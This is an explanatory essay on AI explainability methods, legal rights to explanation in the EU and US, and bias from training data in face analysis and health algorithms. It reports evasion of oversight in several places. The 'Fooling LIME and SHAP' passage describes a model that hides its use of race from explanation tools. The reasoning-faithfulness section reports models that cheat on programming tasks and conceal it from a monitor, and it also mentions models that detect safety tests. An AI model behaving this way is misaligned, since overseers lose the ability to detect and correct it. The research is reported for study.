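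The results depend heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues tested the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They asked what changes would have given each of five students an average prediction. With a crude measure of distance, one student needed an earlier grade average of 8.4 and another needed −1.6, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 4. The results became sensible once they divided each change by how much that feature typically varies between people.

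The method also showed that the network used race. One black student would have had an average prediction if his exam score had been 33.5 instead of 28 and he had been "white". Race also changed in the other black student's explanation, but not in those for the three white students, so anyone who read only the white students' explanations would have had no sign of this. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual can show that a fact mattered but not that it didn't, and they think large statistical studies are better at finding systematic bias.

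There may be many ways to change a result, and the bank decides which to report. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several. Their method also treats each fact as if it could change alone. If a model counts both income and time at the current address, a woman who raises her income by taking a job in another city might make the recommended change and still not get the loan, because she has just moved.

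### Testing the explanations

An explanation can be clear and convincing without being true of the model. One popular method for images is the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that seem to have mattered most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) designed two tests for these maps. One of the researchers, Moritz Hardt, had helped organise the first FAT/ML workshop.

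The first test replaced a network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned was left. A map that reflected what the network had learned should have changed. The second test shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network to memorise them, so that it did no better than chance on new images. Two simpler methods passed both tests. But Guided Backpropagation drew nearly the same picture of a bird however much of the network was scrambled. People found its maps convincing because they outlined the bird, but they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any learning.

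*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that sanity-check results depend on the task. When images contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed a modified test. This is a reason not to discard the method altogether, but a user with an ordinary photograph of a bird still can't tell whether the map shows what the network used or just the bird's outline, because there is no correct map to compare it with.

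LIME and SHAP have a different weakness, which Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019). Both methods test the model on artificial cases, many of which look nothing like real people. Slack and colleagues built one model that decided purely by race and another that ignored race. They then trained a detector to tell real cases from artificial ones, and used it to send real people's cases to the racist model and the artificial cases from LIME and SHAP to the harmless one.

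They tried this on ProPublica's data on 6,172 defendants in Broward County, crime figures for 1,994 American communities, and data on 1,000 German loan applicants. The hidden model used race in the first two datasets and gender in the third. They report that standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag the hidden feature as important in any test case. Researchers were still proposing defences in 2025, in the paper *SHLIME*.

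A dishonest bank could use the same trick on a regulator, but it would not have fooled ProPublica, whose reporters compared what happened to real people. When given real people's data, the model in this experiment labelled every black defendant high risk and everyone else low risk. The attack is a reason to test outcomes as well as ask for explanations. Outcome testing is less reassuring for the advanced AI models that Rost describes, which can detect safety tests and adjust their outputs without anyone having built a detector.

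Different methods often give different answers, even when nobody is cheating. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) reports interviews with data scientists who used these tools, 84% of whom had run into this in their daily work. Methods can disagree without being faulty. In the loan example, the contribution of income is 0.2 if it comes first, 0.4 if it comes last and 0.3 on average, and each figure is the correct answer to a slightly different question. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way of training models so that different explanations of them agree more often. This would make data scientists' work easier, but explanations that agree can still be wrong.

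### Do explanations help people decide?

Most researchers have not tested whether people understand their explanations of opaque models. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported in 2025 that a team there had searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found only 126, or 0.7%, that had tested their methods on people. This figure somewhat overstates the problem, because many of the papers made no claims about people. But about half of the papers that claimed their methods were understandable to humans offered no such test.

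Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran a series of experiments in which 3,800 people used a model to help them estimate the prices of New York apartments. The model was a simple formula that used either two features or eight. Some people could see the formula and others saw only its predictions. As expected, those who saw the two-feature formula were better at working out what the model would predict. Surprisingly, they did not follow its advice more closely, and people who saw either formula were worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted them.

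This seems to conflict with DARPA's finding that explanations help most when the AI is wrong. But the tasks and explanations were different, and a list of weights doesn't reveal a mistake as a highlighted patch of snow does. An explanation's usefulness probably depends on whether it shows users something they already know is irrelevant. The graduate students knew that snow has no bearing on whether an animal is a dog or a wolf, but a loan officer who learns that a model relies on how many months an applicant has lived at her address may not know whether it should.

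### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Cynthia Rudin urged people to stop explaining black box models used for important decisions and to use interpretable models instead. She argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because one that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to it and make the original unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it misdescribes the model in one case out of ten, and a defendant can't know whether his is one of those cases.

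People usually defend black boxes as more accurate. Gunning and Aha see "an inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, and they illustrate it with a graph on which neural networks are the most accurate and the least explainable. They call the graph "notional" because it plots no measurements. Rudin objected to an earlier version of it for this reason. In her experience, when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age and previous convictions, simple models usually do about as well as complicated ones after some careful work. She also expects this in theory, because many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple.

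Her favourite example is a short set of rules based on the Broward data. The rules predict that someone will be arrested again within two years if they are a man aged 18 to 20, are aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or have more than three previous offences, and they predict no arrest for everyone else. They are about as accurate as COMPAS. They also show clearly how sex affects the prediction, which the judges in *Loomis* could not establish about COMPAS.

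Rudin's argument is very strong for tables of facts about people, the kind of data used by most of the systems that Citron and Pasquale criticized. It is weaker for photographs and text, where a single pixel or letter means nothing by itself. Rudin's group has built networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of it with parts of birds in the training photographs, and these are nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. But nobody has built an interpretable model that can do what the best language models do.

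Demichelis goes further, arguing that fixed rules would remove the flexibility that makes neural networks useful. He also defends incomplete explanations. In a story by Jorge Luis Borges, mapmakers draw a map as large as their empire, and later generations find it useless. An explanation, like a map, must contain less than what it describes. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands completeness, but Rudin's complaint is about accuracy, and an incomplete explanation can be useful only if what it includes is true.

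Part of her objection doesn't apply to counterfactual explanations, because they don't approximate the model. The statement that £4,000 less debt would have changed the result comes from running the actual model, so it is true of that model, even if it reveals little else about it.

Durán looks outside the algorithm for reasons to believe its output. In his view, which he calls computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing an output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true outputs. He compares this with the way scientists trust a microscope.

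One of Durán's cases is BenevolentAI, a system that researchers used early in the Covid-19 pandemic to search for existing drugs that might help. It picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug. A supporter of transparency would want to trace how the system connected the drug with the virus, while Durán would ask whether the methods behind the system were sound. Clinical trials later found that baricitinib helped hospital patients, which was much better evidence for the drug than either approach would provide.

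Durán's approach works best when someone can check the model's answers. A bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can check only some of them. The bank may still be justified in relying on a model that is right about 95% of applicants, but an applicant who thinks she is among the other 5% needs a reason she can dispute.

### Inside a language model

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are hard to explain with any of these methods. They produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, and they contain billions of learned numbers. LIME and SHAP can estimate which words in a question mattered most, but not what the model did with them. Researchers in a newer field, mechanistic interpretability, try to work out the steps inside the model.

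A single artificial neuron in these models usually responds to many unrelated things, so researchers look for patterns of activity across large numbers of neurons. In 2024 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, identified millions of such patterns in one of its models. One was active whenever the text or an image concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers strengthened it, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This experiment provides better evidence than a saliency map, because the researchers changed something inside the model and the output changed as they had predicted.

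Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how such patterns lead to one another in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Patterns for Dallas activated patterns for Texas, which helped produce the answer, Austin, though this intermediate step did not appear in the model's text. When the researchers replaced the Texas patterns with those for California, the model answered Sacramento.

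The method has serious limits. The researchers traced the steps using a more readable substitute for parts of the model, so Rudin's objection to approximations applies. They therefore had to check their findings by intervening in the original model. They reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Also in March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind found that a popular way of isolating these patterns was worse than much simpler methods at detecting harmful requests, and they decided to give that technique less priority.

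That November, researchers at OpenAI tried something closer to Rudin's approach. They trained small language models in which nearly all the connections were zero, so that each task used only a few parts. They could then follow how a model decided whether to close quoted text in computer code with a single or a double quotation mark. But for now, language models built this way need far more computing power than ordinary ones of the same ability.

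### Can a model's own account be trusted?

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Anyone can read this reasoning, but nothing guarantees that it matches how the model reached its answer. The model produces it in the same way as its other text, by predicting what comes next.

Lindsey and colleagues found a simple case in which a model's explanation of how it reached an answer did not match its computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the total and the other working out the last digit. When it was asked how it had got 95, its answer was the standard school method of adding the units and carrying the one.

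Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, measured how often this happens in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, and they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

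Written reasoning can still be informative despite these figures. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it may need to write out the steps of a harder problem to solve it. In August 2025 the evaluation group METR tested clues that were too complicated for models to use without written reasoning, and the models' use of them was almost always visible in the text. That March, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had found that a second model that read the reasoning caught 95% of cases in which a model cheated on programming tasks, compared with 60% for one that saw only its actions. But when they trained the model to avoid writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. Developers who punish bad reasoning may therefore lose the ability to see it.

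MYCIN's recaps were unsatisfying, but they repeated rules the program had used. If a bank asked a language model to assess the woman's application and the model wrote that her debts were too high, she could not assume that her debts had affected its assessment. The bank could check by resubmitting the application with £4,000 less debt, and then with a different address.

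## Does the law give people a right to an explanation?

The woman whose bank refused her a loan cannot run tests on its model, so what she learns depends largely on what the law requires the bank to tell her. In the European Union, the main rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Scholars disagreed for years about whether it gave people a right to an explanation. In 2025, the EU's highest court ruled that it did, at least when a machine makes the decision.

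### From a French law to Recital 71

The idea is much older than the GDPR. A French law of January 1978 gave people the right to know and challenge the information and reasoning behind any automated result used against them. It also barred courts from basing a judgment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 extended similar rights to other EU countries. People could ask about the "logic involved" in automated decisions about them, and had some protection against important decisions that a machine made alone.

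The GDPR kept both protections. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person get a human to intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision.

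Articles 13 to 15 also require organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions. Organisations must volunteer this information around the time they obtain someone's data (Articles 13 and 14) and provide it when the person asks (Article 15).

Recital 71 goes further, stating that people should be able "to obtain an explanation of the decision". But a recital, which is part of a law's introduction, is not binding by itself. It explains the lawmakers' aims and helps judges interpret the articles.

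### The argument over "meaningful information"

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, two researchers at Oxford, wrote that the GDPR would effectively create a "right to explanation". They thought an explanation should at least show how the facts fed into a model relate to its predictions, so that someone could find out which facts mattered most, or whether belonging to a minority made a loan less likely. They saw this as a challenge for computer scientists, and many papers on explainable AI later cited the right as a reason for the research.

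Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that the GDPR contained no such right. They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining a particular decision. If the bank used Model A, it could give a general explanation by telling every applicant that debts and missed payments lower the score. To explain why it refused this applicant, it would have to tell her that her two missed payments had lowered her score by 80 points.

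Wachter and her colleagues thought the law required only an explanation of how the system works in general. The European Parliament had wanted the binding text to require an explanation of the decision, but the final version mentioned it only in the recital. Articles 13 and 14 apply before there is any decision to explain. They argued that Article 15 must also be about the system in general, because it uses the same words and refers to the "envisaged consequences" of the processing. They still recommended adding a right to an explanation of the decision to the binding text.

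Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed, arguing that information is meaningful only if the person receiving it can use it, especially to exercise rights such as contesting a decision. They also doubted that explaining how a system works in general could be separated from explaining a particular decision. Someone who knows Model A's formula and her own finances can work out that she scored 480, and why.

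This works for Model A but not for a neural network, which nobody could work through by hand. Selbst and Powles's argument about usefulness is stronger because it does not depend on the type of model. The argument from timing is also weak for Article 15, since people can make a request after a refusal as easily as before it.

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale asked whether the right would do much good even if it existed, in a 2017 article subtitled *Why a 'Right to an Explanation' Is Probably Not the Remedy You Are Looking For*. Most people lack the time and expertise to challenge an algorithm, and the two warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right that few can use gives the impression that everyone is protected. An explanation given to one person may also fail to show that a system treats a whole group badly. Edwards and Veale put more hope in rules that make organisations assess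 a system's risks before using it, and in bodies that can act for many people at once.

### Is a credit score a decision?

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interprets European law when national courts ask it to, but the national courts decide the cases. The CJEU had its first opportunity to interpret Article 22 in 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

The case, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), involved SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice had allowed SCHUFA to keep its formula secret from the people it scored. In the new dispute, a lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its methods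 in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret.

SCHUFA also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to order the company to do more. OQ challenged the refusal in an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

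SCHUFA had calculated OQ's score but said it had made no decision. The Wiesbaden judges had noticed that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not find out how the score was calculated, because SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it and the lender would not know.

The CJEU closed the gap by reading "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. Article 22 applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA's calculation met both conditions. It was automated, and the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Producing a score is therefore an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

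Credit scoring remained legal after the ruling, but SCHUFA needed to qualify for one of the exceptions in Article 22. The Wiesbaden court could find only one possible basis for an exception, a German law that regulated the use of scores but not their production, and it seriously doubted that this law was enough. The CJEU left that question to the German judges.

Under this ruling, a company cannot avoid Article 22 just by having a clerk at another company formally make the final decision. But the CJEU did not specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply. Refusing nearly everyone below a cut-off is clearly enough, but the answer is less clear for a bank whose staff overrule the score in a third of cases. Article 22 might not apply to such a bank at all. Its applicants would then have a person who could change the decision, but no right under Article 22 or Article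 15(1)(h) to learn how the score was made.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not afford it. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recounts her attempts to find out why.

Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its logic. The agency claimed trade secrecy and challenged the order in court, but lost in October 2019. It had told CK little except that it gave certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". The judgment was final, and the City of Vienna had to enforce it. But the city decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had given CK no new information since losing. She then sued the city.

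The Vienna court asked an expert what the agency ought to disclose. The expert listed the personal data the agency had used, the formula, the value it had given CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different facts counted as the same. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores from the six months before and after CK's, all calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check its account. She had good reason to check, because the information the agency had sent her suggested that her credit was very good, yet the phone company had turned her down.

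In February 2025 the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The judges reasoned that the information is meant to help people use their right to contest an automated decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The judges also relied on Recital 71.

This is close to what Selbst and Powles had argued. Wachter and her colleagues were correct that a recital cannot create a right by itself, but the judges found the right in Article 15 and used the recital to help interpret it. The court also required an explanation of both the process and the result, so a general description of the system would not be enough.

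The CJEU also held that the company could not just send CK a complex formula or a detailed account of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company must describe the procedure it "actually applied" so that she can understand which of her data it used, and it cannot refuse because the process is complicated. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if the facts about her had been different.

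That is a counterfactual explanation, the kind that Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed with Chris Russell. The court might be satisfied if the loan applicant were told that she would have got the loan with £4,000 less debt. Companies can produce such statements for a neural network as well as for Model A, which makes the ban on using complexity as an excuse more realistic. An approximation like LIME's could be riskier, because it may not describe the procedure the company actually applied. The court did not discuss LIME or any similar method in its judgment.

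A short explanation suits someone who wants to know what to do next, but a consumer organisation looking for discrimination might learn more from the formula. The judges' preference for short explanations therefore leaves much of Edwards and Veale's objection unanswered.

### Who may see the secret?

The CJEU also limited companies' use of trade secrets to withhold explanations. An agency that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU ruled that EU countries cannot decide the outcome in advance, as Austrian law had done by generally denying people access when it would reveal a trade secret.

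A European court hearing a case about a credit agency can insist on seeing the calculation, even if the person who complained does not get to see it. This resembles the closed-door review that Citron and Pasquale had proposed for credit scores. In *Loomis*, by contrast, the Wisconsin judges upheld the sentence without learning how the score used gender.

This leaves people dependent on the reviewer. CK had wanted to check the agency's account for herself. The CJEU held that the agency must explain any difference between the result it had sent her and the one that led to her refusal, but it did not say that she must receive the list of other people's scores, so she might have to trust an official to compare them. After her first victory in court, she had also needed more than five years of further proceedings to establish what she was entitled to, over a contract worth €120 a year. Few people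 would go to so much trouble, as Edwards and Veale had predicted.

The GDPR may change. In November 2025, the European Commission drafted a regulation that would amend it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, according to Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*. The draft would make it easier to justify a fully automated decision as necessary for a contract, even if a person could have made the decision instead. EU governments agreed their position in October 2026, and the European Parliament is due to settle its own in February, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The two must then negotiate before the changes can become law.

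### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act contains a second right, which covers some decisions that Article 22 does not. If an organisation uses the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems to make a decision about someone, *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk) lets that person ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

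The high-risk systems are those listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The list includes AI used in hiring, education, policing and credit assessment. The decision need not be solely automated. If a loan officer carefully considered the score before refusing a loan, the applicant could still ask what part the score had played. Similarly, under draft guidelines that Kowalski summarises, the high-risk label does not depend on whether a human is involved.

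Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, concludes that it matters only when the GDPR does not entitle someone to an explanation. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that mostly means decisions in which a human played a real part. Article 86 may give people affected by these decisions less than the GDPR gives others. An account of a system's "role" could be vaguer than an account of the procedure it followed, and the article has no procedure for handling trade secrets like the CJEU's.

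It is hard to say whether people can use this right yet. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 27 July, another part of the Digital Omnibus came into force. It postponed the AI Act's requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 but kept the general start date for the rest of the Act, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows. The campaign group EDRi, in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), blames the delay on pressure from industry, Germany and their political allies.

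*Article 113* on artificialintelligenceact.eu sets out the amended dates. The postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading it has applied since August 2026. But it gives a right to an explanation only for high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the first section of Chapter III, which does not yet apply to Annex III. A bank could therefore argue that its scoring model will not legally be high-risk until December 2027, and that nobody can claim an explanation before then.

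An applicant could reply that lawmakers listed the parts they wanted to delay and left Article 86 off the list. She could add that Annex III already names credit scoring, so it is clear which systems Article 86 covers. The bank's argument seems slightly stronger, because a right that refers to high-risk systems is hard to apply without the rule that defines them, but a court could reasonably side with either.

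Even if the applicant won, the right would be hard to use before December 2027. The postponed sections include the duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped to make a decision about them, so she might not know that a system was involved. They also include the duty of developers to give their customers enough information to understand a system's output, so a bank that had bought its model might not be able to explain the output to her.

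### American reasons for refusing credit

U.S. law gives people no general right to an explanation, but Regulation B requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. A lender normally has thirty days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must either give the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them within sixty days. The lender cannot simply say that she failed to reach the required score or did not meet the lender's internal standards.

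The duty applies whether a person or a machine made the decision, so an American lender cannot avoid it by adding a human reviewer. But it covers only credit, and under the regulation's official commentary, lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone.

The commentary also suggests ways of choosing the reasons, one of which is to compare the applicant with people who only just passed and report the factors on which she fell furthest below them. Suppose the bank uses Model A, and people who score 500 have on average an income of £30,000, debts of £16,000 and one missed payment. The applicant earns the same and owes less, but her second missed payment puts her 40 points behind. The bank would therefore give missed payments as its main reason. This is accurate, but she cannot undo a missed payment, and she would not learn from the notice that paying off £4,000 of debt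 would get her the loan. A counterfactual explanation would include that but might leave out the missed payments, so she would be better off with both.

A lender that uses a neural network may not know which factors to report. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that administers Regulation B for most lenders, said in a May 2022 circular that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if doing so means they cannot give specific and accurate reasons. A lender cannot defend itself by saying that it does not understand its own model. The CFPB also warned, as Rudin had, that methods of explaining a model afterwards only approximate it, and said that lenders must be able to check that the approximation is accurate.

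A second circular, in September 2023, covered the government's sample checklist of common reasons. A lender may not tick the nearest box if its real reason isn't on the list. If it cut someone's credit because of what she had bought, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would have to give more detail about the purchases. CompuCredit would then have had to tell its customers that paying for counselling had counted against them.

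An agency can easily abandon guidance of this kind. In May 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. Whatever their standing, the two circulars only interpreted a duty that comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B. Withdrawing a circular repeals neither, so a lender that uses a neural network must still give specific and accurate reasons. Without the circulars, though, the lender would have more room to argue that an approximate explanation is accurate enough.

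## Why did attention move to training data, and can biased data be corrected?

A lender can give every applicant accurate reasons, publish all its code and still discriminate, because bias can come from the data used to train a program. Word2Vec, which Google released in 2013, turns words into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare how people use them. Its code is public and contains no rule about men or women. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues used a version trained on news articles to complete the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to", and the result was "homemaker". The stereotype came from the articles, because the code gives similar numbers to words that appear in similar sentences.

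Something similar could happen at the bank. Suppose it labels its past applications "approved" or "refused" instead of "repaid" or "defaulted", and its loan officers used to turn down most people from one district. The model that fits those labels best will also give lower scores to applicants from that district. An auditor could read every line of the fitting algorithm without finding a mistake. To find the bias, she would have to look at the training data and find out who labelled it.

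Deleting the district from the data may not help, because other facts can stand in for it. Ferrara gives the example of redlining, the old practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. Its effects can persist in a credit model's training data and count against creditworthy minority applicants. In a 2020 article reprinted for students in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus discuss a similar problem with tools for parole decisions. Such a tool could ignore ethnicity but still use the number of previous offences, which biased policing may have affected. Since most data are biased in ways like these, researchers may have to choose between removing nearly everything and keeping data they distrust.

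### The faces that were missing

Face-analysis software made the problem easy to see, because anyone can check whether a program has labelled a photograph of a woman "male". Companies usually reported a single accuracy figure for all faces. In a test set the US government designed to be geographically diverse, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were women with darker skin. A program could misclassify all of those women and still be 95% accurate.

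Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, built a more balanced test from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which all had many women in parliament. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six skin types, which the researchers grouped into lighter and darker. They then ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, and counted the errors:

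| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The photographs from the African parliaments were generally of lower quality, which could have explained part of the gap. To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa separately, because its pictures were sharp and consistent and its parliament included people of many skin types. Microsoft's product made no mistakes on South African men or lighter-skinned women, but it misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women.

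The obvious explanation was that the companies had trained their models on too few such faces, but Buolamwini and Gebru could only suggest this because none of the companies had disclosed its training data. Like ProPublica's reporters, they had shown what a closed system did but could not show why.

They sent their results to the companies in December 2017, and all three had released new versions by the following August. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates fell from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. IBM reported a much better result, an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, by counting only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. Amazon's product, which was not one of the original targets, misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women that August.

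This is good evidence that naming companies can make them improve their products. It is weaker evidence about the effect of training data, because IBM and Microsoft implied that more diverse data had helped but did not publish the details. Success at one task is also weak evidence of success at others. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested 189 programs, including ones that check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

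Making facial recognition more accurate also did not settle who should use it. After the protests against racism in June 2020, IBM left the facial recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to the police, at least for a time.

### Cost in place of illness

Collecting more faces can help when the labels are right. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), a study of American hospital patients, found a label that was unsuitable for its purpose.

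Many health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra nursing and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so the systems use algorithms to choose who gets in. At the hospital in the study, patients with risk scores in the top 3% qualified automatically. For patients in the rest of the top 45%, a doctor received their details and considered whether the programme would help. The researchers had scores, medical records and insurance claims for 6,079 black patients and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

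Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the score needed for automatic entry, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The algorithm did not use race, but it used the predicted cost of each patient's care as a measure of health. Less money is spent on black patients than on equally ill white patients because black patients have a harder time getting care.

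To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced the white patient just above the cut-off with a sicker black patient just below it, and repeated this until the patients on either side of the cut-off were equally ill. Black patients then made up 46.5% of those who qualified automatically, up from 17.7%.

A conventional fairness test might have missed all this. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later paper on health data, notes that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups. It would have passed a test that treated cost as the true measure of need, much as COMPAS could pass a test that treated arrests as the true measure of crime. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that this was not model bias in the usual sense, because the decisive mistake was choosing cost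 to measure need.

The algorithm's stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs, and by that standard it failed. Predicting cost was an understandable choice, since very ill people usually need expensive care. It might even have been the right approach for a hospital that only wanted to save money, and the argument would then have been about the hospital's aims.

Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the bias because they had the algorithm's inputs, its target and data on what later happened to the patients. Outsiders rarely have all three. The remedy was also fairly simple. The researchers tried a version based on more than future costs and reported an "84% reduction in bias", according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*.

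New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the product, Impact Pro. FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* quotes their demand that the company either stop using the algorithm or show that it did not discriminate. Obermeyer's team was already working with the developer on changes, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

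In November 2019 the University of Chicago's Booth business school started an initiative to help health systems check their own algorithms. The initiative often found the same fault, which the school's *Holding Algorithmic Bias at Bay* calls "label-choice bias". Its *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) tells organisations to work out what an ideal algorithm would predict before they measure how well the real one predicts.

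### Losers, snobs and philanthropists

In *The Trouble with Bias*, a talk at the NIPS conference in 2017, Kate Crawford distinguished harms of allocation from harms of representation. A system causes a harm of allocation when it withholds a resource or an opportunity, such as a sick patient's place on a programme. Harms of representation occur when a system depicts a group of people in a demeaning way. A search engine that shows criminal-record advertisements beside names common among black Americans causes a harm of representation, even if nobody who sees the advertisements is hiring. Harms of allocation are easier to count, and Crawford thought researchers had given them too much attention.

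Two years later Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen published *Excavating AI*, an essay about a harm of representation on a large scale. It examined ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million labelled pictures that researchers at Princeton and Stanford had presented in 2009. The researchers took the categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and the pictures from internet searches. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the pictures. The workers sorted an average of 50 a minute.

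ImageNet became famous through an annual contest to recognise objects, which a neural network won easily in 2012. It also had more than 2,800 categories of people. Some were harmless, such as "cheerleader", but others included "bad person", "drug addict" and many racist and misogynistic terms. ImageNet labelled a child in sunglasses a "failure, loser", and a pregnant woman asleep on an aeroplane a "snob". It had separate categories for assistant and associate professors, although a person's academic rank isn't visible in a photograph.

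To let people see the effects, Paglen's studio trained a model only on the person categories and put it online as ImageNet Roulette. Visitors uploaded photographs, and the program drew a box around each face and labelled it. Ruiz (2019) writes in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images* that it labelled one journalist a "pipe smoker" and a "flight attendant", but people of colour reported that it labelled them with racist slurs.

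Roulette is strong evidence about the dataset but weaker evidence about products in use. Crawford and Paglen designed it to expose the worst categories, whereas most researchers used the contest's 1,000 categories, only three of which were of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Crawford and Paglen reply that large companies now sort people in similar ways, using labels that outsiders can't inspect.

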